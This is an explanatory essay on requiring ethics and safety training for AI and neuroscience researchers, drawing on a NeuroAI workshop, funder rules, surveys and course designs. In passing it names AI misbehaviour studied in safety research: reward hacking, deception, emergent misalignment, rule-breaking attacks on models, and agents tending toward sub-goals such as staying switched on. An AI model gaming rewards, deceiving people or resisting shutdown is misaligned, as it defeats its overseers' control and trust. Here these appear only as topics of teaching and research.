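# Ethics and safety training for AI and neuroscience researchers: whether to require it, and how to credit safety work in grants and hiring

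## Where the proposal came from and what is already required

Ethics and safety training aims to keep scientists and engineers from doing harm through their work. Ethics training covers how to notice, reason about and act on the moral questions that research raises, including harm to people who never took part in it. Safety training covers how systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, through technical measures such as testing and monitoring or organisational ones such as giving a named person the power to halt a release. Research universities in the United States already teach some research integrity because federal funders require it. Some people in AI and neuroscience also want to make ethics and safety a standard or compulsory part of degree programmes. They want grant panels and hiring committees to credit safety contributions, meaning work that makes AI or neurotechnology less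 likely to cause harm, whether or not it leads to a publication.

### A workshop list and what became of it

One recent statement of these wishes comes from a workshop on NeuroAI, the field that tries to improve AI with findings from neuroscience. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, convened it in Arlington, Virginia, on 27–29 August 2025. About seventy researchers and programme managers attended. The workshop's report, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, January 2026), is almost entirely about the science, including bodies, robots, memory, energy use and chips. Ethics training comes up in the appendix, where the organisers printed two lists of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

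Students and postdocs wrote one of the lists, and they counted ethics and safety education and the institutional resources for it among the weaknesses, along with siloed departments and limited public outreach. They named three gaps in ethics and safety. The first is that researchers need more foresight about the risks of what they develop, which the students and postdocs suggested drawing from the history of previous failures. The second is that the field lacks standard principles on ethics and the use of AI. The third is "Evaluating ethics/safety contributions in grant evaluations or hiring decisions".

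The proposal consists of about thirty words of notes. The participant list names five scribes, all doctoral students or postdocs, and two additional students, so perhaps seven people were behind it. They included no curriculum and no method for scoring a safety contribution. They also did not ask for compulsory training, which a student or researcher must complete to graduate, hold a grant or keep a post. Their word "standardization" comes closest, but they applied it to principles, and a field can agree on principles without requiring anyone to take a course. They did not specify what form the teaching should take. It could be a stand-alone course on ethics or safety, or embedded ethics, in which lecturers add short ethics sessions to ordinary technical courses and tie them to the content.

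The other list, which Yulia Sandamirskaya of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences compiled from all the working groups, has one line on the subject: "Better ethics training is needed". It is the last of five remarks about training. The other four concern scientific skills and the shortage of people who know both neuroscience and computing. The organisers scheduled twenty minutes for training and workforce development, and no session for ethics.

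Most participants also wrote a personal statement, but nobody used it to argue for or against teaching ethics to researchers. When the writers discuss ethics, they usually have the machine in mind. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, wants AI agents to acquire values while they develop, as children do, and Fellous suggests that artificial emotions could help AI systems weigh their own decisions. Shihab Shamma, who studies hearing and engineering at the University of Maryland, is closest to the students in mood. He is disturbed by the prospect of machines that seem to feel and complains of "our current apathy", but he proposes no teaching.

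Barbara Oakley, an engineering professor who writes about how people learn, argues that well-meaning education policies often persist because they feel right and not because they work. She is criticising how education schools train teachers and does not mention ethics courses, but a sceptic could easily raise the same objection to them, and only evidence about outcomes can answer it.

A larger group of participants then turned the report into a position paper, which first appeared in April 2026. In its redraft of 1 October 2026, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) makes the request more firmly than the workshop had, saying that bringing AI ethics into training programmes is necessary and "should not be deferred". It also gives reasons. Robotic assistants, prosthetics and brain-computer interfaces can injure people, which raises questions of liability that purely digital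 AI does not. Systems that model emotion could manipulate their users. Systems that go on learning after release are hard to certify, because the system in use is no longer quite the one the regulator tested. The community is also still small enough for the people building the technology to set its norms themselves.

All 32 authors, including Oakley and Shamma, approved that text, which is the best sign that senior people in the field agree with the students, at least in general terms. But the agreement is limited. Zador and colleagues' own plan for doctoral training includes neuroscience, cognitive science, dynamical systems, control theory and rotations through other laboratories, but not ethics. The students' point about grants and hiring does not appear at all.

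### Integrity, ethics and safety

The students wrote "Ethics/Safety", and discussions of training often treat ethics, safety and research integrity as a single subject. A team building a brain-computer interface to turn neural signals into speech for paralysed patients can serve as an example.

Responsible conduct of research (RCR) is the established form of research-integrity training, covering matters such as misconduct, authorship, data handling and the treatment of subjects. For this team, it bears on whether the volunteers gave informed consent and whether the published paper includes the sessions in which the decoder performed badly. Ethics, in the sense of wider consequences, extends to people outside the study. It includes whether an employer or a police force might one day want the device, and who keeps an implant working after the company that made it has closed. Safety concerns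 how the decoder itself behaves, including what it does when an electrode shifts and whether it can produce a sentence the patient never intended. It also covers how anyone would notice such a problem and who can switch the decoder off.

Doing well at one of these does not guarantee doing well at another. A lab with accurate records can still build a decoder that produces words the patient never meant to say, and a thoroughly tested decoder can still be used in interrogations. Most studies of training measure research integrity, and success in teaching students to cite properly may be weak evidence that a course can teach them to anticipate a failure.

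Training in AI is further complicated because the people who would teach ethics and those who would teach safety mostly belong to separate research communities with different accounts of what goes wrong. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AI safety began with philosophers who worried about machines more capable than people, and it became a technical programme. It studies problems such as reward hacking (a system collects its reward without doing the intended task), distributional shift (the data a system meets in use differ from its training data) and how to supervise systems whose work humans can no longer easily check. Safety specialists tend to trace failures to badly specified objectives. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its specialists work on fairness,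 accountability and transparency in systems already in use, and they tend to trace failures to the institutions and historical inequities that shaped those systems.

Some in the AI ethics community argue that AI safety's attention to speculative catastrophe draws money and talent away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Some in the safety community reply that "justice" and "inclusivity", though important, give an engineer little to implement. A syllabus has limited hours, so a department deciding what to teach will face both complaints.

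Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the distance between the ethics and safety camps. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same camp, and only 9.5% of the papers used vocabulary from both. The gap looks narrower among individual authors. Of the 4,564 with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both camps. A single keyword is enough to put an author in that mixed group, so the figure probably overstates the overlap, but it suggests that many researchers have at least encountered the other side's concerns.

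These data cover papers, not courses, but lecturers mostly teach what they know. A university that requires "AI ethics" without specifying the content may get a course on biased hiring software from one lecturer and a course on deceptive models from another. Both courses may leave out topics a neuroscientist would expect, such as the privacy of brain data or the long-term care of people with implants. Full safety training also needs material that both communities tend to skip, such as incident reporting and the authority to stop a project, which older branches of engineering have taught for decades.

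### What funders and legislators already demand

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, requires training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) only for certain types of award. Under a notice issued in 2009 and updated in 2022, students, fellows and early-career scientists must take RCR instruction if they are supported by an NIH training, fellowship, career-development, research-education or dissertation award. The notice sets a minimum of eight contact hours, at least once at each career stage and at least once every four years. NIH wants substantial live discussion and does not normally accept online modules alone. The rule does not cover postdocs paid from ordinary research project grants, though many universities teach everyone anyway.

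NIH suggests topics and leaves the syllabus to the institution. The suggestions include conflicts of interest, record-keeping, peer review and authorship. One of the roughly ten topics covers the scientist's place in society and the environmental and societal effects of research, but all of them have to fit into the same eight hours. The suggestions cover safety only as safe laboratory practice, which protects the people at the bench, and none of them concerns how an AI system fails once it is in use outside the laboratory.

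NSF's rule covers more people but is less specific. Under the America COMPETES Act of 2007, a university applying for NSF money must have a plan to train and oversee the students and postdocs supported by the grant in the responsible and ethical conduct of research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended the requirement to faculty and other senior staff, effective July 2023, and added mentoring and research security (roughly, the protection of research from theft and foreign interference). NSF doesn't set a number of hours or a curriculum, and each university writes its own plan and certifies that it has one. A university could meet the requirement with anything from a good seminar on the social effects of neurotechnology to an afternoon slide presentation on plagiarism.

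Six of the seven trainees on the workshop's participant list were at American universities that take federal research money, so several had presumably already taken RCR training. If so, they were complaining about the content of that training rather than a lack of it. The NIH and NSF rules also apply only where there is federal funding, so they don't cover a researcher at an AI company with no federal grant. Zador and colleagues note that industry has computing power, data and engineering talent that academic groups cannot match.

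The EU's AI Act originally required every organisation that provides or deploys AI systems in the EU to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among its staff. This rule took effect in February 2025, according to *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and possible harms, but it does not define "sufficient".

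That rule lasted less than eighteen months. In November 2025 the European Commission called it an "unspecified obligation" and proposed shifting responsibility for fostering literacy from firms to itself and the member states. The legislators compromised by keeping a weaker duty on firms in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026. The new Article 4, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires firms to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, whereas the old article required them to ensure a result. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by another law firm, Steptoe, the law now requires no specific level of literacy, and the Commission and member states must help firms with their efforts.

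The European Union's legislators wrote in the recitals that strict obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that the burden fell particularly on smaller enterprises. They did not argue that the training had failed to teach people anything. Their retreat therefore counts against vague mandates more than against mandates in general. Anyone who wanted to turn the NeuroAI students' notes into a graduation requirement would also have to specify how much training is enough.

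The change makes little difference to researchers, because the Act hardly applied to them before. Its opening chapter, available as amended in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A doctoral student who trains a model for a thesis has no duty under Article 4. But if her university uses an AI tool to screen applicants, it must support the AI literacy of its admissions staff.

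For neuroscience, the newest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It covers devices and methods that read or alter activity in the nervous system, and mental privacy is one of its main topics. UNESCO recommendations are addressed to governments and are not binding, so any education or training this one recommends becomes mandatory for neuroscience students only if a ministry, funder or university requires it.

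## The case for compulsory training

Supporters of compulsory training argue that researchers settle important design questions before anyone outside the project looks at their work, and that review boards often lack the technical knowledge to catch problems. They also argue that when training is voluntary, the people who most need it are the least likely to sign up, and that a field can agree on norms more easily while it is small. They conclude that every researcher should have the training near the start of a career.

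Different people have made these claims, usually one or two at a time. Early choices, weak review boards and a small field are reasons to offer good training, but the case for requiring it also depends on the claim about who volunteers.

### Early choices and weak review

*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020), a paper by two Oxford doctoral students and two of their ethics teachers, argues that review boards for biomedical and social research often lack the expertise to judge projects that use AI, and that companies' internal ethics committees may have a conflict of interest. It calls for researchers to do part of the ethical work themselves. In one of its examples, a researcher who shares code on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing software, can accidentally leave in a password that gives anyone online access to participants' data. A review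 board that approved the study's consent forms would have no reason to check the code for passwords.

In a more serious example, an algorithm that guided the care of millions of patients in American hospitals underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, but cost was a poor measure of illness because patients had unequal access to care. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that education has an advantage over regulation, procurement rules and monitoring, which all act after somebody has built the system.

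Supervisors, co-authors and journal referees see a good deal of most projects, so it is too strong to say that nobody else reviews these choices. Independent investigators did find the cost problem, but only after hospitals had put the algorithm to use, so a better complaint is that the review came too late. Training could have helped here only if it had covered what the data measure as well as research integrity.

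The claim about review boards has a different weakness, since poor boards are also a reason to improve the boards. Yuan and colleagues themselves list the alternatives: recruiting data scientists as members, training existing members, and making industry committees more open about how they decide. They also concede that somebody would have to check the quality of the researchers' training, and that new committees set up to do this might bring back the old problems of oversight.

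The case for compulsory training depends on boards letting bad work through, and researchers' complaints about boards do not always support that claim. *Untapped ethical resources for neurodegeneration research* (Robillard, Federico and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 193 people in the United States working on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. One respondent complained that boards hold up good work because their members do not understand the practical limits and timetables of research.

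Some informal evidence suggests that researchers and reviewers make different mistakes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes eleven pilot training sessions for a mix of ethics reviewers, engineers, students and policymakers. Computer scientists and other technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem in a scenario and overlooked the rest. Participants playing reviewers wanted to fix everything at once, sometimes with dozens of measures, and had trouble judging which were feasible. If these habits are common, trained researchers would be useful alongside competent boards but would not be a good substitute for them.

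### Who would volunteer

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the best available evidence on who knows about AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

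Field asked respondents how well they knew various concepts. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The problem is how to get AI systems to pursue human values reliably. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on). The respondents who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

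This fits the claim that those who need training would avoid it, but is far from proving it. Field did not ask whether anyone would take a course. Some of the relationships are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was only −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about a risk tend to read about it. Not knowing a term also doesn't make someone incompetent. Forty-three percent of the same experts had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data.

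About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People with a prior interest in safety may have been more likely to answer, as Field acknowledges, so AI researchers as a whole may be less informed about safety and less sympathetic to it than his sample.

He also gave each participant one of four short readings at random. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shifts were too uncertain to attribute to the readings. Five minutes of reading is a poor proxy for a course, but the result should discourage anyone who expects a brief compulsory session to change the minds of people who are unconcerned.

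Lombera, Fine and colleagues (2010), in *Ethics in Neuroscience Graduate Training Programs*, surveyed Canadian neuroscientists at all levels of training. They found that 88% of respondents were interested in ethics and 96% wanted more ethics content related to brain research and its clinical use. If neuroscientists who didn't respond felt the same way, departments would only have to offer ethics courses, not require them. Lombera and colleagues identified a lack of time, resources and expertise as the main barriers.

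People who don't care about ethics are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Robillard and colleagues invited 1,034 holders of federal grants and asked them to pass the invitation on to their teams, so fewer than one in five of the people they reached can have replied. Even among those who replied, the obstacles to considering ethics included a lack of interest and the feeling that ethics was irrelevant to the research or somebody else's job. A voluntary course cannot reach people with these attitudes, though extra resources could deal with the other obstacles.

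Students selected themselves for Harvard's first course on AI safety, CS 2881R in autumn 2025. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who taught it, told students at Harvard and MIT that to apply they had to submit a "Homework Zero", which involved reproducing a published result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. The class had about 65 students.

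Those students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5 in Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), compared with 3.99 for the department. Rinberg thinks it would have gone less well with undergraduates, because the teaching relied on students who wanted to learn and would interpret vague instructions charitably. A required course could not rely on having such students. Staffing would also be a problem. Roughly four people had expressed interest for every student in the class, and Rinberg stresses how much time the staff spent on the students they had. A university that made such a course compulsory without hiring more teachers might make it worse for keen students in order to reach reluctant ones.

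### What students learn now

Ethics requirements in computing are patchy. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a review of 250 computing programmes, of which 33% required a stand-alone ethics course. In a sample of 100 American bachelor's programmes it also cites, 55% required some ethics, either in a separate course or within a technical one. An older study it cites found ethics content in only 12% of technical machine-learning courses.

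Degrees in AI itself do no better. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) collected the requirements of 66 undergraduate majors and 87 minors as of April 2026. An AI ethics course was compulsory in 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors. These figures exclude ethics taught within other courses, so some students in the remaining programs may well get a little. They also do not measure how much the ethics courses cover safety.

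Giancotti and colleagues examined what 36 American health-AI programmes, ranging from single courses to master's degrees, advertised about their teaching between April and July 2026. Ethics appeared in 29. Only eight covered where data come from and how that limits a model, including who is missing from the records and how a clinic's routines shape what staff write down. None of the seven master's programmes covered this. Of the 92 instructors the researchers could identify, 70 came from computational disciplines and three from the social sciences or humanities.

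The two counts aren't quite comparable. Giancotti and colleagues counted a programme as covering ethics if its public material mentioned ethics, fairness, privacy or regulation at all, but counted it as covering the origins of data only if the material explicitly described that content. Some lecturers surely teach the subject without advertising it. The sample was also small and not random, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of programmes covering data origins is 12% to 38%. The gap still matters for anyone drafting a requirement, because a rule that every health-AI programme must teach "ethics" would change nothing in four-fifths of these programmes and would not oblige any of them to teach students to ask whether cost is a good measure of illness.

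The neuroscience figures are older. *Neuroscientists Need Neuroethics Teaching*, a 2009 letter to the journal *Science* by Sahakian and Morein-Zamir, reported that most neuroscience students at the UK's Russell Group of research-intensive universities got no formal teaching in neuroethics, the ethics of brain research and its uses. This was based on discussions with members of the group, not a survey. Lombera and colleagues interviewed programme directors in Canada and found formal ethics education in over half of programmes, and in 90% of those funded by training grants. The higher rate among grant-funded programmes suggests that attaching conditions to funding is an effective way to get ethics taught.

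A later analysis of neuroscience curricula in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom found ethics training in 52% of courses. It was mandatory in 82% of those, or about 43% of the total. The most prominent topics were the treatment of human and animal subjects, misconduct and data handling, which are all matters of research integrity. Only 3% of courses mentioned dual use, the possibility that research could be used for harm. Neuroscience students seem to have had a fair amount of compulsory training already, but rarely on the questions the NeuroAI students raised.

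### Small fields and full timetables

The claim about small fields comes from the NeuroAI position paper of October 2026, which argued that the people building the technology can still set its norms themselves. Undergraduate AI degrees offer some support, because departments are writing their requirements now. Muzny and colleagues counted 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April, and they note that university approval for a new AI degree can take one to two years. A department that leaves ethics out of the first version will probably need another round of committee approval to add it.

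Seventeen years after Sahakian and Morein-Zamir's letter, the president of a charity that funds work on neuroscience and society was still complaining that universities too often treat ethical reasoning as an addition to scientific training (Dana Foundation, *Training Scientists for a Changing World*, 2026). One could conclude that neuroscience missed its chance to set a norm while the field was smaller, or that appeals achieve little without a requirement.

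But a small community does not need a compulsory course to set norms. The heads of a few dozen laboratories could simply agree that every project proposal will include a page on foreseeable harms. A small field also has few people qualified to teach the subject, although some may work at researchers' own institutions without the researchers realising it. Over half of Robillard and colleagues' respondents worked at institutions with a bioethics centre, yet many saw a lack of ethics resources as an obstacle. And a field that fixes its syllabus early may choose the wrong one, especially in AI, where the list of known failures changes every year.

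The most common practical objection is that the curriculum is full. Sahakian and Morein-Zamir conceded that students and lecturers already had challenging schedules. Dougherty, who teaches computer science at the US Military Academy, accepts that courses on the theory of computation are dense and that many lecturers have already had to cut topics. He replies that courses on machine learning and software engineering are under similar pressure and have found room, usually for a single class session or less. This is a good argument for short sessions inside existing courses, but a weaker one for a separate required course, which takes a whole slot in the timetable.

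The AI majors that Muzny and colleagues studied take up an average of 65.5 of the 120 credits in a typical American bachelor's degree. A three-credit ethics course would be about 5% of the major and 2.5% of the degree. Over a third of the majors already fit one in, so for most, the objection that there is no room reflects a preference about what else to teach. The objection is stronger for the most crowded major, which takes up almost 107 credits, and stronger still for minors, which average 19 credits and have only about six credits of required AI courses. A compulsory ethics course would take up nearly half of those six.

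Doctoral students take fewer courses, and the programmes designed for them are short. Twelve or even thirty-six hours of training is a small part of a doctorate. The burden is greater for the staff who must prepare and teach it, and Yuan and colleagues expect adding ethics to research training to be a substantial expense.

Other critics find the idea insulting. An angry neuroscience blogger reprinted Sahakian and Morein-Zamir's letter in *The trouble with "neuroethics"* and asked why anyone should single out neuroscientists when chemists, economists and taxi drivers also face ethical questions. The blogger wrote that only psychopaths are unable to consider the ethical implications of what they do. One of Robillard and colleagues' respondents said more mildly that teaching bioethics can seem like "teaching right from wrong".

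Prégent and Grinbaum have a reply to this objection in the opening line of their paper, which says that an engineer can know that fairness matters without knowing how to design a fair system. They cite a survey by Evans and Maris (2026), in which practitioners were more confident in some professional tasks than others and had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. The objection would succeed if the courses only told adults to be good, but on this view they teach a professional skill, which decent people can lack. The blogger is right about consistency, however. Anyone who accepts the argument for neuroscientists and AI researchers should accept it for other scientists whose work can do comparable harm.

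### What a requirement could contain

Oxford's doctoral training centre in Health Data Science is the clearest example of a programme that builds ethics into a degree and expects every student to study it. Students on the four-year programme come mostly from mathematics, statistics and computer science. They take three lecture courses. One covers data protection law, and another covers current problems in data science, such as bias, misuse and environmental impact. The third teaches responsible research and innovation, and gives students a framework for testing the ethics of their own research ideas.

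Students then have to apply what they have learnt. In the first year, each student does two group data challenges and two individual projects, and must present an ethics impact assessment of each, covering the harms, the benefits, and how to reduce the harms and increase the benefits. Halfway through the second year, they present an ethics impact assessment of their planned doctoral research to their supervisors and the class. This work is compulsory, but only for people who chose to apply to that programme.

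The students' accounts in Yuan and colleagues' paper suggest what they took from the training. The first goes through a project stage by stage and identifies decisions that would otherwise have looked purely technical, such as how much computing power to use or how to interpret a model's results. The second describes the discomfort of people who are used to optimising something and find that ethical debates end without an answer. It sorts problems by how clear the answer is. Consent for personal data has established rules. There is no agreed answer on whether to tell participants about a disease discovered by accident, but researchers clearly should decide on a policy beforehand and tell participants what it is. Other problems offer only trade-offs, for which the students recommend "being reasonable", a mixture of instinct, the informed views of peers, cultural norms and attention to harm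 and benefit.

These accounts are thoughtful, but two students published them with their own teachers. Yuan and colleagues say it is too early to know whether the training will produce responsible researchers. The training they describe is also mostly about ethics, with little on safety.

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, offers a much smaller model for departments that cannot redesign a doctorate. Its certificate in responsible AI takes twelve hours of live teaching, according to Mila's *TRAIL* page. The three modules cover AI ethics and moral dilemmas, practical tools for finding and reducing risks, and practice in impact assessments. The course is open to students and researchers affiliated with the institute, and its description does not say it is compulsory. Mila has certified 120 people since 2023. It reports that 93% of participants would recommend the course and 74% think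 it significantly influenced their approach to research. Participants gave these opinions shortly after a course they had apparently chosen to take, and nobody compared their later research with that of colleagues who did not take it.

Neither programme offers much of the safety training that older branches of engineering have developed, but the University of York's doctoral centre does. SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes it as the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. Its subject is lifelong safety assurance, or building and maintaining the evidence that a system is safe as the system and its surroundings change. It draws on safety science, law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as AI. The 35 partners include the Health and Safety Executive, the medicines regulator,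 a body that investigates healthcare accidents, and companies in aviation, cars and shipping. People from such organisations know how to report an incident and how to decide whether a system may stay in service. No university could ask every researcher to spend years on safety, as York's specialists do, so the centre's value to a general training requirement would be in producing people who could teach the required course.

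Harvard's elective *CS 2881R* (2025) covers another kind of safety. Its syllabus includes attacks that trick models into breaking their rules, reward hacking and deception, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses. Groups of students presented experiments related to each week's topic. The course met thirteen times for two and three-quarter hours, about thirty-six hours in all. Attendance was mandatory, but enrolment was optional. The prerequisites included proofs, probability and the ability to train a neural network, which would exclude many neuroscientists.

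The syllabus also says that Barak works at both OpenAI and Harvard, and that students are welcome to raise any concern about this. Several guest lecturers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Students who distrust an instructor's connections can avoid an elective but not a compulsory course, so a university that required the course would have to be more careful about who teaches it and whether students hear from critics of the companies. Some of the Harvard students had already asked for more time to challenge the guest speakers.

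### Testing competence

Training requirements are often set in hours because attendance is easy to check. Prégent and Grinbaum's framework is more useful here than a list of topics because it defines what a trained person should be able to do: spot which features of a project raise ethical concerns, connect each concern to a recognised requirement such as privacy or human oversight, choose practical measures to deal with it, and recognise when one measure undermines another. For instance, extensive logging makes a system more accountable but weakens its users' privacy.

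A three-hour session starts with half an hour of theory. Small groups then work on a case for ninety minutes, using a checklist of questions and a long list of possible measures, and defend their decisions in a general discussion. In the version for engineers, one case is RoboCab, a fictional self-driving taxi. It picks up a patient at a hospital entrance on a rainy night and blocks an ambulance for two minutes. On another trip, its boot will not open at an airport. The software records this as a hardware fault, and the taxi drives away with the passenger's medication still inside. Participants have to work out which design decisions led to these events and may propose no more than eight measures, which forces them to prioritise.

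The pilots involved 432 people, but 250 of them were engineering students in a single exercise and only 15 were working AI researchers and engineers. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what anyone learnt. They found that beginners could not complete all four tasks in the time, and wrote an easier version that leaves out choosing measures. This is a problem for supporters of a short requirement, because practitioners say that choosing measures is the skill they lack. Three hours of compulsory training would probably not be enough for newcomers to reach it.

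A test of competence could use the same kind of case. Students would receive one they had never seen, list the main problems and a limited set of measures, and then defend their choices in person. Two markers could score each written answer without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. Scoring would be hard because there is no single right answer. In the pilots, lawyers tended to start with privacy and discrimination while engineers started with robustness, and groups sometimes still disagreed at the end. Markers would have to judge the quality of the reasoning, and a department would need to know that two markers usually agree before using the result to decide who graduates.

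Safety is easier to examine, because an examiner can plant a fault. A student could be given a dataset whose label measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness, or a model that fails on one group of patients, and have to find the problem and propose a fix. In a related method, Harvard asked students to reproduce the main result of a published safety paper and then extend it. Rinberg liked this because the work was demanding and the result fairly easy to check, but he warned that AI tools might eventually make it too easy. These tools can also write a plausible ethics statement in seconds, so a written assessment completed at home is now weak evidence of competence. Oxford has students present the assessment to people who know the project, which is harder to fake, and supervisors could check a year later whether the assessment had led the student to change anything.

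## The case for teaching ethics inside technical courses

Supporters of teaching ethics inside technical courses think a separate course gives students the wrong idea of whose job ethics is. In the Harvard engineering school's article *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, Alison Simmons, the philosopher who co-founded Harvard's embedded ethics programme, says stand-alone courses can be great but can suggest that ethics is something to think about after the "real" computer science is done.

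Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, designed an elective on intelligent systems and ethics in 2015, and by its second year 140 students were competing for 30 places. Yet *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) reports that even the students who were earnestly committed to ethical reasoning lost sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical design task. If that is typical, students who already know some ethics still need practice at raising ethical questions while they design something.

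Teachers at Northeastern University describe several beliefs that let their computing students leave ethics to other people. Some students think that a technology is only a tool, so its users are responsible for any harm. Others expect a compliance team to deal with problems later, assume that anything legal is acceptable, or believe that every ethical problem has a technical fix. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the university's modules aim to counter each of these beliefs. A lecturer can probably do that more easily by discussing a particular design than by discussing ethics in the abstract.

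The argument is strongest for harms that come from a design choice, such as using the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. It is weaker for harms that come from how people use the finished system. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Widder and colleagues (2023) that software engineers' ethical concerns were mostly about how others used their work, and that the engineers had little influence over those uses. A lecture on databases does not naturally raise the question of whether to work on weapons at all. A separate course has room for that question, although an analysis of more than a hundred technology-ethics syllabuses found none that covered military uses.

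### How Harvard builds a module

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme began in spring 2017, when one doctoral student in philosophy wrote modules for four computing courses. The method has changed little since. Before term starts, the computer scientist teaching the course meets a philosopher, usually an advanced doctoral student or a postdoc. They go through the course material and choose an ethical problem that arises from it, early enough for the philosopher to learn the technical background.

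The philosopher then picks readings, writes a case and plans the class activities, in consultation with the lecturer. They teach one or two sessions together. The philosopher also designs an assignment and a way to assess it, and the philosopher, the regular teaching assistants or the students themselves do the marking. This takes the lecturer about three hours. Grosz and colleagues advise lecturers to attend the session, mention ethics in other classes and count the assignment towards the grade, even slightly, because students otherwise treat the module as optional.

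In the machine-learning course, the module opened with philosophical theories of when discrimination is wrong. Students then discussed an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed in sales jobs at a large retailer and recommends fewer African American than white applicants. They learnt several mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that some of them conflict. For the assignment, they had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

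Most of the pilot modules covered ethics and very little safety. The one for the programming-languages course came closest to safety training. Students had just learnt to verify that a program meets its specification, and in the module they considered what an ethical specification would include. A program can meet its specification and still hurt someone if whoever wrote the specification missed a hazard.

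### Contact tracing in Toronto

The University of Toronto publishes the teaching materials for its modules. One module, *Contact Tracing* (2021), takes up two one-hour classes in a first-year programming course. Its technical topic is the graph, a data structure that stores a set of points and the links between them. In a contact-tracing system, each point is a person and each link is a meeting at which a virus could have spread. When someone tests positive, the system follows the links to find the people it should warn.

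Students consider what data a contact-tracing app might record, and an exercise shows them that the app can reveal private facts nobody entered. The lecturer then gives each group a fictional person from the University of Toronto worksheet *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 1*. Serge is a gay banker who has not come out to his religious family. A record of his visits to his boyfriend, Isaac, could out him, but Isaac has a chronic illness and Serge is afraid of infecting him. Mike is an international student who walks dogs without a work permit and could be deported if the app shared his contacts with the government. Afet volunteers with homeless people and needs to know when she has been exposed to infection, but she distrusts companies that collect personal data.

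Each group decides whether its character would care more about privacy or public health, and which details of the character's life explain why. For homework, each student writes one paragraph answering the same questions about a new character. Using characters lets students argue about a sensitive subject without having to declare their own views.

In the second class, students learn that anonymizing the data does not solve the privacy problem. Collecting less data works better, since a system cannot leak what it never stored, but it also gives health officials less information. Students then have to justify a design to someone who wanted a different trade-off, such as Sahar, a public health official in the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 2* who wants travel histories to track new variants.

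The technical and ethical lessons depend on each other here, as supporters of embedding ethics in technical courses say they should. The ethical part is still fairly easy, because the worksheet tells students who is affected and what each person fears, which an engineer on a real project would have to work out.

### What the evaluations measured

The Harvard pilot covered 14 courses over three semesters, and the organisers gave students a short survey after each session. In every course, more than 80% of respondents agreed that the session was interesting. In all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. The organisers had no comparison group, and the surveys missed anyone who skipped the class. Grosz and colleagues hypothesise that repeated modules will make ethical thinking habitual. They thought before-and-after surveys of single courses would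 be of little use because each module is so small, and they wanted to follow students through their degrees and into their careers.

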